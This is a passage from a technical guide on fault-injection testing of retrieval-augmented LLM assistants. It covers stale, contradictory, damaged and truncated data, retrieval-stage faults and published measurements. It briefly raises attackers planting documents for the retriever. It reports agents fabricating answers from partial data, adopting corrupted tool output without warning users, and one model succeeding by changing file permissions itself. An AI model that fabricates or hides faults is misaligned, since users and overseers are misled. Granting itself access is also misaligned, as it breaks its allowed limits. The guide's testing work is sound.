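The ten faults on the invented list are all accidents. An attacker who plants a false document in the collection may make a similar change, but chooses it for its effect. The attacker can word the passage so that the retriever ranks it first, check whether the assistant repeats it, and try again.

Average failure rates over random faults are poor evidence about attacks. Suppose an assistant checks expenses against a travel policy, and one in 1,000 possible changes to the policy would make it approve any expense. A tester who injects 100 random changes has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing all such changes. The tester could then report a failure rate of zero, even though an attacker needs to find only one of them.

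Iannillo and colleagues limit their tests to everyday production problems and exclude attacks. *AgentCheck* includes four security faults as a separate family, but it also combines the scores for all twelve faults into a total out of 120, so an agent can offset a weakness against attacks by handling timeouts well. Even a perfect score on the security faults would cover only attacks prepared in advance. A team concerned about planted documents needs a separate test in which someone tries to mislead the assistant, and should report the worst result and how much effort it took to produce.

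### Choosing combinations

Two faults together can do damage that neither does alone. The invented employee has three unused holiday days. If only the carry-over rule is missing, the answer does not change. If only the last row of the leave record is missing, the assistant computes ten days, but the rule limits the answer to "five". If both are missing, no limit applies and the likely answer is "ten".

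Ten faults make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Running every pair on all 160 questions five times would take 36,000 runs, compared with 8,000 for the single faults. Some pairs can be left out because one fault prevents the other. For example, there is no row to delete if the staff database doesn't reply.

Among the rest, faults with a shared cause should come first. If the document store and the staff database run on the same server, one outage will hit both. Pairs of a fault and the safeguard against it should come next. Both cases in Pandey and Singh's catalogue that involve cost and usage controls began with trouble at the model provider, which is when those controls have to work. In one case, a brief error made 100 agents retry at the same fixed interval, so they exceeded the provider's rate limit every time and 25% of requests failed permanently.

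A fault that removes a backup is also a good choice for a pair. *When Messages Go Wrong* describes an older method, lineage-driven fault injection, which targets the dependencies whose loss is most likely to invalidate a result. Testers can do something similar with the evidence labels in the reference set. If two documents both give the hotel limit, deleting only one may have no effect, so the tester deletes both. Past incidents can suggest further pairs, since Wu's reports are meant to identify which individually harmless conditions occurred together for the first time.

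Choosing faults in neighbouring pipeline stages takes more care because, as Leung and colleagues note, errors early in the pipeline often cause later ones. A failed search may itself cause a poor ranking, in which case injecting the poor ranking separately would add nothing.

For the policy assistant, these rules might leave eight pairs, or 6,400 runs. The tester runs each fault alone first to be able to tell whether a pair does more harm than the worse of its two faults. *ReliabilityBench* likewise tests timeouts, rate limits and partial responses both separately and mixed.

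### Keeping the test itself safe

Netflix injects faults into its live service, where the usual damage is a video that doesn't start. In an LLM-based system, a wrong answer about leave or expenses can mislead an employee long after the experiment has ended. Gaikwad's drafts require a test environment isolated from production traffic, with an injector that nobody can reach from the production controls. Iannillo and colleagues also intend their injector for staging, a separate copy of the system used before release.

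The staging copy of the policy assistant contains invented employees. Its email and leave-booking tools only record each request and return a realistic reply. The model usually still runs at an outside provider, so the test needs its own account and spending limit. Pandey and Singh's 100 retrying agents were part of an evaluation, and on a shared account they could have used up a live service's rate limit.

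Testers should mark synthetic errors so that engineers don't investigate them as real failures. Iannillo and colleagues add a header to each altered response, and Seyedghorban and colleagues write the fault's type and identifier into the trace, the step-by-step log of the run. The mark must stay out of the text that the model reads, or the model may respond to the mark instead of the fault.

A stop rule sets in advance when to end the test. AWS's *Stop conditions* explains that testers using Amazon's fault injection service can tie the rule to an alarm on steady-state measures such as response time or number of retries. When the alarm goes off, the service ends the experiment and removes the faults. AWS (2024) later added a "safety lever" that stops all running experiments in an account's region and blocks new ones. Response times won't reveal wrong answers, so the tester of the policy assistant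 also repeats a few clean control questions between batches and stops if one of them unexpectedly fails.

After every stop, the tester also clears caches and conversation histories. An error message left in a cache led to the invented "platform crisis" in Wu's system, and data left over from a faulted run could spoil the next clean run in the same way.

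## Injecting faults into data sources

A tester can remove a row from the leave record in the invented policy assistant in two ways. Fault LEAVE-01 removes it from the reply before the reply reaches the model. The staff database stays complete, so another route to the data, such as a monthly report, would still show the row. The tester can also delete the row from a copy of the database. Every query and report then gives the same incomplete record, so comparing them doesn't reveal the missing row.

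### Getting the fault into the index

A change to a database normally takes effect at the next query. A change to a document takes effect only after the index is updated, because the assistant searches the index instead of the files. Until then, the assistant still finds the old text, and the system appears robust to a fault that never reached it. Deleting a file can also leave its chunks in the index. A stale index that makes the assistant keep quoting a withdrawn policy is worth testing too, but it is a separate fault and needs its own record.

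Rebuilding the index can also change the results, for example if a newer version of the software splits documents in different places. The tester therefore builds two indexes with the same software and settings, one from an untouched copy of the collection and one from the faulted copy, and uses the first for the clean runs.

The tester then checks the stored file, the index and the text the model receives during the run, because a faulty chunk has no effect if the retriever never returns it. Some document stores make the last check easy. *ContextNest* (2026) specifies a store that records every access, including the version number of the document the agent read.

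| Fault | Change to the copy | Index rebuild | Check before the run | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Delete the file and its chunks | Yes | A search for a sentence that occurs only there finds nothing | Use another valid source, or report that the documents don't contain the answer |
| Outdated version | Replace the current file with an older one | Yes | The index has the old wording and not the new | Give the period that the document covers and warn that the rule may have changed |
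| Contradictory copies | Add a second copy with one value changed | Yes | The index has both values | Use the copy that is clearly in force, or report both |
| Damaged text | Change a word, number or table heading in the extracted text | Yes | The indexed chunk differs from the original in the intended place | Point out the unclear passage instead of guessing |
| Truncated table | Delete the last rows | Only for tables inside documents | The assistant's own query returns fewer rows | Report that the data is incomplete |
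| Changed column | Rename a column, swap two columns or change the unit | Only if the index includes column descriptions | A fixed query fails or returns the changed values | Look up the current column names and units, or report the problem |
| Locked or forbidden file | Hold a lock, or withdraw permission to read | No | An attempt to read from the assistant's own account fails | If locked, retry once or twice and then report it; if forbidden, use a permitted source or report it |

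Most of these responses require a clue. If last year's policy has no date and the store contains nothing newer, the assistant cannot tell that the rule has changed. The employee still gets a wrong answer, but only the people who maintain the documents can prevent it. A silent fault is therefore worth running in two versions, one with a clue and one without. The first tests whether the assistant uses the clue, and the second shows how much damage the fault does without one.

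### Last year's leave policy

The invented company's current policy sets the carry-over limit at five days, but last year's set it at ten. Suppose someone restores an old backup, and last year's version replaces the current one in the document store.

The tester first compares the two versions of the leave policy. Of the 160 questions, 40 rely on the policy, and 12 of those have a different answer under last year's rules. The tester stores both answers for these 12. The other 28 are a control, since their answers should stay the same. If the system's answers to these 28 get worse, something besides the rules has changed, such as where the software splits the text.

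Next, the tester puts last year's file into a copy of the collection under the current file's name and rebuilds the index. A search for the five-day limit should now find nothing, and a search for the ten-day limit should find a chunk. If the first search finds a staff handbook that repeats the five-day limit, the assistant has two contradictory sources, which is a different fault from the intended one.

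The test runs each of the 12 questions five times with the fault and five times without it, for 120 runs in total. The employee with three unused days isn't useful for this test because three is below both limits. For the employee with eight unused days, the correct answer is five.

| Answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "Eight." | The assistant applied last year's rule without a warning, which is a failure |
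| "Eight under the 2025 policy, but I found no policy for 2026." | The right response with these documents |
| "I can't find the current rule." | An honest failure |
| "Five." | Correct, but the leave policy didn't supply it, so the tester looks for another source in the text that the model received |

Published results suggest that models will often answer from an outdated document without warning the user. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. They gave models an outdated document with questions the models had answered correctly without it. On the medical questions, the document overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% from Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their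 prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A company assistant may well have such an instruction, because its answers are supposed to come from company documents.

A newer model, GPT-5.5, lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers but 2 of 15 on platform policy. The paper doesn't clearly state which instruction GPT-5.5 received, so these figures aren't comparable with the others. All the figures cover questions the model could answer unaided, but the policy assistant's model never learned the company's current limit, so it may follow the old document even more often.

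A document's date is a weak clue to whether it still applies. Ahmed and colleagues asked 50 questions twice with the same document, once for a date when the guidance was valid and once for a date after its replacement. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When a sentence in the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47. The tester can try this by adding "This policy ends on 31 December 2025" to the old file and today's date to the prompt. If the assistant then warns the employee, the company can fix the problem by putting an end date in every policy.

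An old version is sometimes the right source, such as when an employee asks how many days the company allowed in 2025. *VersionRAG* (2025), a study of retrieval from documents that change over time, includes similar questions about what a law said on a particular date. Such questions don't belong among the 12.

### Contradictory copies

If the restored backup adds last year's policy without removing the current one, the assistant has access to both, and similarity search does little to help it choose between them. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit.

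*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) measured the effect of storing old values alongside new ones, using four sets of questions about changing software. An ordinary RAG system gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases when it had to answer, and in 5% to 30% when it could decline. The lower figures come largely from refusals, so they don't show that the system got better at choosing the new value. The 15% was for software version numbers, where the model could guess that the higher number was newer.

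Contradictions can also come from mistakes. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) introduces DRQA, a test set that pairs each business question with one correct document and others that are false, outdated or noise. A tester should record false and outdated copies as separate faults because they call for different responses. Validity dates can show which of two versions is current, but they don't help if someone mistyped the limit in a document from the same month. In that case, the assistant should report both values and name the documents.

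An LLM can write contradictory copies of documents, but someone has to check them. *ConflictRAG* (2026) used GPT-4o to insert conflicts into existing questions and documents, and human reviewers found the intended conflict in 91 of 100 samples. If copies without the intended conflict stay in the test, they could make the system look better than it is. Search-and-replace is safer for changing a single number, such as a limit of five days.

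### Text damaged in scanning or parsing

Many documents arrive as scans or PDF files, and a program called a parser turns them into text. A parsing error can change the meaning without changing many characters. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone had struck out "ninety (90)" and left a deadline of sixty days. The parser lost the strikethrough and produced "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model's response attributed the confusion to drafting errors.

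The most realistic way to produce such damage is to degrade an image of the page and run the real parser on it. In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added watermarks and background marks to page images and thickened or thinned the letters. They adjusted the effects until a second person could no longer tell the altered pages from naturally worn ones. They then ran three parsers on pages with three levels of damage. The drawback is that the tester can't choose which words come out wrong.

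Testers can choose which parsing errors to inject by editing the extracted text. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 240 types of parsing error, each graded by severity, and 90 harmless variations. The researchers work at LlamaIndex, which sells a parser. Their scheme gives a heavy penalty for reading 1,250 as 1,350 and none for dropping the comma. The harmless variations are useful as controls, since they shouldn't affect the assistant's answers. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) has real errors to copy, including an extra digit that made a software timeout ten times longer.

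Layout damage is also worth testing. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) found that disturbing a page's structure harmed retrieval far more than erasing an area of the same size. A tester might shift a table's headings by one column or merge two columns of text.

Zhang and colleagues check the damage by comparing each question's evidence with the damaged text. They count the question as unaffected if more than 95% of the evidence survives in order. One wrong digit in a 100-character passage leaves 99% intact, so the question would still count as unaffected. For the policy assistant, the tester should look in the damaged text for the exact number or word that decides the answer.

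In Zhang and colleagues' tests with small models from 2024, even the best parser lowered the overall score by 14% compared with perfect text. Severe damage cut the performance of most retrievers and models by nearly half. Parsers and models have improved since, but a good parsing score still doesn't guarantee good answers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, where GPT-5 wrote the answers, parsing accuracy was 83% for documents whose formatting carries meaning, such as strikethrough or coloured text, but only 53% of the answers were right. For pages with watermarks, parsing accuracy was 80.5%, yet 90.2% of the answers were right, because the surrounding text made up for the damaged characters.

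### Truncated tables and changed columns

To truncate a table, the tester deletes its last rows or cuts off a spreadsheet file partway through. The missing rows have to affect the answer. The tester can easily add a clue that rows are missing, for example by starting the invented leave record with "3 absences" and then listing only two.

A renamed column is usually an explicit fault. If the assistant queries "days_taken" after the column is renamed, the database returns an error and the assistant can look up the new name. Changing the unit from days to hours is a silent fault because it returns no error, but the values may be implausible. For example, a five-day absence becomes 40, which is more than the employee's annual entitlement of 25 days. Swapping the columns for days taken and days booked is also silent, and the values might all look plausible.

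*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested several faults of this kind, including swapped column meanings, results with the wrong label, and outdated data dictionaries, which explain what each column contains. With faults injected, a GPT model's success rate on 118 tasks fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on which of three agent frameworks it used. These figures include the 14% to 26% of runs in which no fault reached the agent. If those runs succeeded as often as clean ones, the drop in the remaining runs was roughly 30 to 53 points.

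Newer or larger models may do better, though not reliably. On 24 tasks with faults in labels, columns or retrieved evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 100% to 96% in one framework and from 100% to 71% in another.

Tao and Yin changed only the tools' replies and left the source tables intact, so an agent could find the right value by looking again. When only the first reply was wrong, an ordinary second attempt often helped. When later replies could be wrong too, agents sometimes checked the result and still adopted the wrong answer. A fault in the database is closer to the second case, so tests that corrupt only one reply probably overstate how well systems handle bad stored data.

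### Locked and forbidden files

A tester can lock a database in SQLite, a small database program that keeps each database in a single file, by opening an exclusive transaction from another program. In write-ahead logging mode, other programs can still read during the transaction, so the tester has to try a query first to check that the lock blocks reads. To create a forbidden file, the tester removes read permission and then tries to open the file from the account that the assistant uses. An administrator's account may still be able to read it.

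Neither change immediately affects documents already in the index. But the next time the indexing software runs, it may skip a file it can't read. The refused permission then appears only in the indexing log. The program that answers the employee's questions receives no error, and the employee gets answers from a collection with a document missing.

### The RetryRealistic experiment

Kaynar and colleagues compared nine kinds of fault in a test environment called RetryRealistic. Their agents worked with real files, SQLite databases, a restricted command line and a local web server. Each run started in a new directory. Each of the 30 tasks required two to seven tool calls and had a known answer and a planned way around the fault.

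A fault affected the first call that matched a given tool and, if specified, part of its input. Timeouts, network errors and database locks were transient, with a 50% chance of clearing on each retry. The other six were persistent. Some faults were real errors. For example, the researchers removed a file's permissions so that the operating system produced the error when the file was accessed. They ran every suitable combination of task and fault three times with each of four models, for a total of 2,100 runs with faults.

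| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command ended with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
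| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The figure for partial data is probably an underestimate. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, it changed nothing, for example because the query returned only one row, leaving nothing to cut. If none of the fabrications came from those runs, the rate among runs with altered data was about 56%. A log entry showing that the injector ran doesn't confirm that the data changed, so the tester should also compare the data before and after injection.

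When permission was denied, agents rarely found the planned alternative and mostly reported that they couldn't do the task. When the researchers allowed agents to change file permissions themselves, the success rate of one model, DeepSeek-V4, rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The policy assistant should never do this, because granting itself access to a colleague's file is a security incident even if its answer is right.

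Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained by either. Models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in how often they fabricate. DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% of runs and fabricated in 5.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in 62.9% and fabricated in 19.0%.

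### Silent ingestion

The results suggest that fabrication comes from what Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion, rather than from agents running out of steps after several failed retries. In silent ingestion, the agent accepts faulty data the first time it arrives and builds its answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The rate was only 7.0% in runs where a persistent fault caused a visible error and the agent retried at least three times.

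The comparison isn't conclusive, because agents that retry also tend to face faults that are easier to notice. A further experiment avoided this problem by changing only the content of the tool's reply and keeping the tool, the injection point and the fault's persistence the same.

| Reply | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
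| A message that the data was unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Agents gave more correct answers when they got no data than when they got half of it. The size of the effect depended on the model. For DeepSeek-V4, fabrication fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message, but for Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 37% to 33%. This suggests that the policy assistant's staff database should return an error if it can't deliver a complete leave record.

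Reasoning before acting seems to help agents detect bad data. When the researchers removed the reasoning step, fabrication across all faults rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. An instruction never to invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7% but did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no basis for applying the instruction. A second model that monitored the agents also helped less with partial data than with faults overall.

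Half of the runs used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, whose training data ends in December 2023. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. The pooled percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a system built on a current model would behave, although the difference between partial data and an explicit refusal appeared in all four models.

### How often agents adopt corrupted data

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (earlier titled *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*). They gave 14 models corrupted replies from three tools: a web search, a second LLM that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. In one case, the altered search results named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor.

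The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent received the false content and used it in its answer. Adoption alone doesn't prove bad judgement, since tools are meant to supply what the model doesn't know. The researchers therefore also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

| Corrupted tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
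|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second LLM | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These averages are for plausible errors. When the search results contained an absurd value, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, agents adopted it in 12.6% of cases. A tester who injects only absurd values would therefore greatly underestimate how often agents adopt plausible errors.

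Stronger models did somewhat better on web search, but on a subset of 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted between 49% and 59% of the plausible false answers they received. All four already have successors or stronger rivals, so the rate may be lower for current models.

Users seldom learn that anything is wrong. Of the answers that contained corrupted search results or calculations, 4.2% included a warning, or 1.5% if one unusually cautious model is excluded. But when two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and often contained the correct number. Testers who save the reasoning along with the answer can distinguish faults that an agent missed from faults that it detected but left out of its answer.

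How faulty data reaches a model can affect how often the model adopts it. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations that came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output and 3.8% when it appeared as background text in the prompt. For web search, the rate was highest with background text, at 82.7%, compared with 75.4% for the tool. Yang and colleagues caution that these setups also differed in which tools the agent could use. Even so, pasting a faulty leave record into the policy assistant's prompt is no substitute for changing the database copy and letting the assistant query it.

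## Injecting faults into the retrieval pipeline

The hypothetical policy assistant can answer wrongly even when every document in its collection is correct, because the carry-over rule may never reach the model. The rewriter may change the question, the search may miss the rule, or the reranker may rank it too low. A tester can cause each of these faults without editing the documents, by changing what one stage passes to the next.

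### Changing a call between two stages

In many RAG systems, the stages are separate services that the application calls over a network. A proxy is a program that forwards traffic between the application and these services, so it can also alter that traffic. Naveed and colleagues built their injector on mitmproxy, a proxy that can read and modify encrypted web traffic. The tester only has to route the application's outgoing traffic through the proxy and make the application trust the proxy's security certificate, without changing the application's code.

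Each injection takes four steps:

1. The proxy intercepts a call.
2. The injector identifies the stage from the web address, the model name and the format of the call. Because the rewriter and the generator often use the same LLM service, it also uses the call's content and its position in the run.
3. If the call belongs to the chosen stage, the injector changes the request or the response, keeping to the format of that service.
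4. The proxy forwards the altered call, and the later stages work with whatever they receive.

A reranker usually returns each chunk's position and relevance score. If the injector moves a chunk down the list but leaves its score unchanged, the application may sort by score and undo the fault.

If the second step misidentified a call, the fault would go into the wrong stage. In Naveed and colleagues' tests, fixed rules correctly identified all 80,778 calls from their five pipelines. The rules, plus an LLM for unclear cases, correctly identified 156 of 158 calls to unfamiliar services. Someone testing a single system can write rules for its own addresses and check a few intercepted calls by hand.

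Naveed and colleagues injected retriever faults into only two of the five pipelines, LightRAG and Onyx, because their proxy, mitmproxy, could not alter retrieval in the other three. RAGFlow and Quivr search their vector database inside the application, so there is no call to intercept, and Verba queries its database through a binary protocol that mitmproxy cannot forward. The researchers did not inject faults into LightRAG's reranker because it passes on every chunk it ranks, so moving a chunk down the list doesn't remove it.

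If the policy assistant searches inside the application, the tester can wrap the search function in a few lines of code that edit its results. The tester can also delete the chunks from a copy of the index, but that affects every search in the run, while a wrapper can change a single search.

### Faults for each stage

The table lists faults a tester could inject for the holiday question in the invented example. The rewriter normally turns this question into "annual leave carry-over limit".

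| Stage | Fault | Change | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | Altered rewrite | Response: add, drop or replace a detail | "annual leave carry-over limit 2023" |
| Embedder | Truncated query | Request: keep only the first half | "annual leave" |
| Embedder | Misspelled query | Request: misspell the key term | "annual leave cary-ovr limit" |
| Embedder | Wrong embedding model | Response: substitute a vector from another model | A vector of the right length with unrelated numbers |
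| Retriever | Wrong filter | Request: change a condition on the search | Only documents for contractors |
| Retriever | Withheld evidence | Response: remove the chunks with the evidence | Nineteen chunks, without the carry-over rule |
| Retriever | Empty result | Response: remove all chunks | No chunks, but a success code |
| Reranker | Evidence below the cut-off | Response: move the evidence down | The carry-over rule is sixth, and only five chunks go on |
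| Generator | Distracting passages | Request: surround the evidence with similar passages | The rule stands between passages on sick leave and parental leave |

Several of these faults have the same effect on the generator but need different remedies. Whether the retriever fails to return the carry-over rule or the reranker puts it in sixth place, the model has to answer without it. Better search would help with the first problem, and better ranking or passing on more chunks would help with the second. The tester should therefore save the list of retrieved chunks and the list of chunks passed to the model, as well as the answer.

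An empty result is an obvious sign that something is missing. A wrong filter is harder for the model to notice because the search still returns a full list of passages on the right topic. For example, if an employee asks about leave and the passages all concern contractors, the assistant may apply a rule that doesn't cover the employee.

The retriever tolerates some faults. In a small collection, the query "annual leave" may be enough to find the carry-over rule, in which case the search returns the same chunks as in a clean run. Comparing the chunks from both runs shows whether this happened.

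### Queries and documents from different embedding models

Vector search only works if the same embedding model encoded the query and the documents. Upgrading the model therefore normally means re-encoding the whole collection and building a second index. According to *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this can take days of computing time for hundreds of millions of documents. If someone switches the query model before the new index is ready, the application compares vectors from different models.

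A vector database normally rejects a vector of the wrong length, so the fault is explicit. If two embedding models produce vectors of the same length, swapping one for the other is a silent fault, and the search returns its usual number of chunks. *IVF-TQ* (2026) reports the similarity between vectors that different models computed for the same passages, on a scale where identical vectors score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Two versions of the MiniLM model scored 0.51, and a MiniLM and a BGE model scored 0.24. All three models produce vectors of 384 numbers, so a database would accept any of them.

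In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) used queries from a new embedding model to search an index built with an old one. On three text collections, the search kept 59% to 72% of the new model's recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds. When the old vectors came from GloVe, a much simpler method, it kept 21%.

These figures may be too optimistic. Both studies also tested adapters, which convert new queries to suit the old index. Vejendla reported 95% to 99% of the new model's recall with adapters. Zhao and colleagues measured 64% with the best of five kinds of adapter and 46.8% with a simple one, for an upgrade from MiniLM to BGE that they consider typical. Queries without an adapter would presumably do worse. The two studies used different collections and judged relevance differently, so neither can be used to predict the loss in another system.

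To inject this fault into the policy assistant, the tester encodes the query with another model that produces vectors of the same length, then replaces the original vector in the embedder's response with the new one. Vejendla notes that gradual re-encoding during an upgrade can leave an index with vectors from both models. This state is also worth testing, and the tester can reproduce it by re-encoding half of a copy of the index with the new model.

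### Faulty stages in 1,500 ordinary runs

It helps to know first how often retrieval goes wrong without injected faults. Naveed and colleagues ran their five open-source pipelines on 100 questions from each of three sources, 1,500 runs in total. One source consists of generated documents on finance, law and medicine. The other two contain questions that people typed into Google and Bing.

Two LLM judges, given the right answer and the evidence for it, judged whether each stage had introduced a fault. A third model settled their disagreements. At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs (37%), and 202 of those runs still ended in a correct answer.

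| Stage | Runs with this stage | Runs in which it was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 600 | 42 (7%) |
| Embedder | 1,500 | 10 (1%) |
| Retriever | 1,500 | 227 (15%) |
| Reranker | 900 | 62 (7%) |
| Generator | 1,500 | 329 (22%) |

The pipelines gave wrong answers in 357 runs, and in 252 of those a stage before the generator was faulty. A developer who responded to wrong answers only by changing the prompt or the model would often be working on the wrong stage. However, the count doesn't prove that the earlier stage caused each wrong answer, since the generator may also have made a mistake in the same run.

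The labels are uncertain. The two judges agreed on 94% of their decisions, but most stages are fault-free, so the judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 overall, 0.47 for the rewriter and 0.27 for the embedder. The researchers didn't check the test labels against human judgements.

### How many injected faults had an effect

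Naveed and colleagues then injected faults into 634 runs. The judges, which were not told whether or where a fault had been injected, confirmed a fault at the targeted stage in 345 of them. The pipelines absorbed the other 289, or 46%.

The researchers selected 480 of these runs for their final test set, 30 for each of the 16 combinations of pipeline and stage that the injector could reach.

| Stage | Injected fault | Runs | Confirmed | Confirmed runs with a wrong answer |
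|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | Wrong year added | 43 | 43 | 7 |
| Rewriter | Name replaced by a similar one | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Rewriter | Date or qualifier dropped | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Embedder | Query cut to its first half | 76 | 76 | 16 |
| Embedder | Key name misspelled | 74 | 74 | 3 |
| Retriever | Evidence withheld | 60 | 50 (83%) | 49 |
| Reranker | All evidence below the cut-off | 30 | 20 (67%) | 17 |
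| Reranker | One of several pieces below the cut-off | 30 | 9 (30%) | 9 |
| Generator | Evidence among similar passages | 150 | 33 (22%) | 17 |

The share of injections confirmed as faults falls from 100% at the rewriter and embedder to 83% at the retriever, 48% at the reranker and 22% at the generator. But the table understates absorption, because the researchers gave priority to runs with confirmed faults when they chose these 480. Faults were confirmed in 67% of the chosen runs but in only 23 of the 154 left out, so the rate for all 634 was 54%.

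The labelling rules also explain part of the fall. A misspelled query counts as an embedder fault whatever the search finds, so the judges are almost certain to confirm a fault injected there. The retriever counts as faulty only if none of the retrieved chunks contains any of the information needed, so the judges record no fault if even one useful chunk is still retrieved after the injection.

The share of injections that led to a wrong answer is easier to compare across stages. It was 28% for the rewriter, 13% for the embedder, 82% for the retriever, 43% for the reranker and 11% for the generator. These percentages leave out wrong answers in runs where the fault was absorbed and so not confirmed, but only five of those 158 runs gave a wrong answer.

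Of the 50 confirmed retriever faults, 49 led to wrong answers, but the models probably made up few of those answers. A generator is labeled faulty if it makes unsupported claims or answers when it should decline, and a later stage was faulty in only eight of the 50 runs. In at least 41 of the 49, then, the model probably said that it lacked the information or repeated a passage that didn't answer the question. In one run with withheld evidence, for example, LightRAG replied that it had too little information to give a company's cash flow. The employee still doesn't get an answer, but a fabricated one would be much more dangerous.

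Suppose the tester of the example policy assistant moves the carry-over rule to sixth place, just outside the five chunks the model receives. If a staff handbook among those five repeats the limit, the model still has the evidence it needs. If not, the answer may change, but only for employees with more than five unused days. The tester should report separately how many faults were triggered, how many removed the evidence, and how many changed the answer.

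These results may not apply to larger collections. Each of the three collections contained 108 to 200 documents, so the right passage had few competitors. That may be one reason a misspelled name led to a wrong answer in only three of 74 runs.

### Misspelled and reworded questions

Misspellings harmed searches more in much larger collections. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested altered questions on three collections of 2.7 million to 14.9 million passages in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. Two of the collections, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, are based on Wikipedia, and the third, BioASQ, is based on biomedical articles.

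The researchers altered each question in five ways and made five versions of each alteration. GPT-4o added redundant information, made the tone more formal or made the question ambiguous. A program introduced typing errors into 10% or 25% of the words by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. They ran more than 1,092 experiments with four retrievers and three generators.

The table shows the percentage of relevant passages among the first five results for two of the retrievers. BGE compares vectors, while BM25 compares words.

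| Collection and retriever | Original | Redundant | Formal | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, BGE | 65 | 55 | 62 | 52 | 50 | 34 |
| NQ, BM25 | 36 | 24 | 33 | 24 | 26 | 17 |
| HotpotQA, BGE | 72 | 67 | 69 | 64 | 63 | 48 |
| HotpotQA, BM25 | 61 | 45 | 54 | 49 | 54 | 42 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36 | 33 | 35 | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45 | 25 | 38 | 33 | 36 | 30 |

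A formal tone did the least harm, and typing errors in a quarter of the words usually did the most. On BioASQ, though, redundant information hurt BM25 more than typing errors did, because the extra words match many irrelevant articles. Perçin and colleagues conclude that word-based search, such as BM25, copes better with typing errors, which holds for NQ and HotpotQA when losses are measured in percentage points. But BM25 started from a lower score on NQ, and it lost a larger share of its starting score than BGE did on both NQ and BioASQ.

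To find which stage caused bad answers, the researchers also tested the generators alone, once without any documents and once with only the correct ones. With the correct documents, typing errors in 10% of the words mostly had little effect on the answers. In the complete pipeline, answer quality on NQ closely followed retrieval quality. On BioASQ with vector search, however, redundant and ambiguous questions lowered answer quality far more than they lowered retrieval quality, so the wording must have affected the generator too.

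Altering an employee's question therefore tests at least two stages at once. Naveed and colleagues' injector changed only the text sent to the embedder. The generator still received the original question, which may be another reason they found few wrong answers. A tester of the policy assistant can run both versions, misspelling the question for the embedder alone and then for every stage. If the assistant fails only in the second test, the problem is probably in the generator or the rewriter.

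The generators had only seven to eight billion parameters, and the pipelines had neither a rewriter nor a reranker, either of which might correct some of these errors. Some of the ambiguous questions may no longer have the same right answer, because GPT-4o was instructed to make each question unclear. If "How many days can I take into next year?" could refer to holiday or to training days, a test that expects "five" would wrongly count a request for clarification as a failure.

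### Chunk size, retrieval depth and random passages

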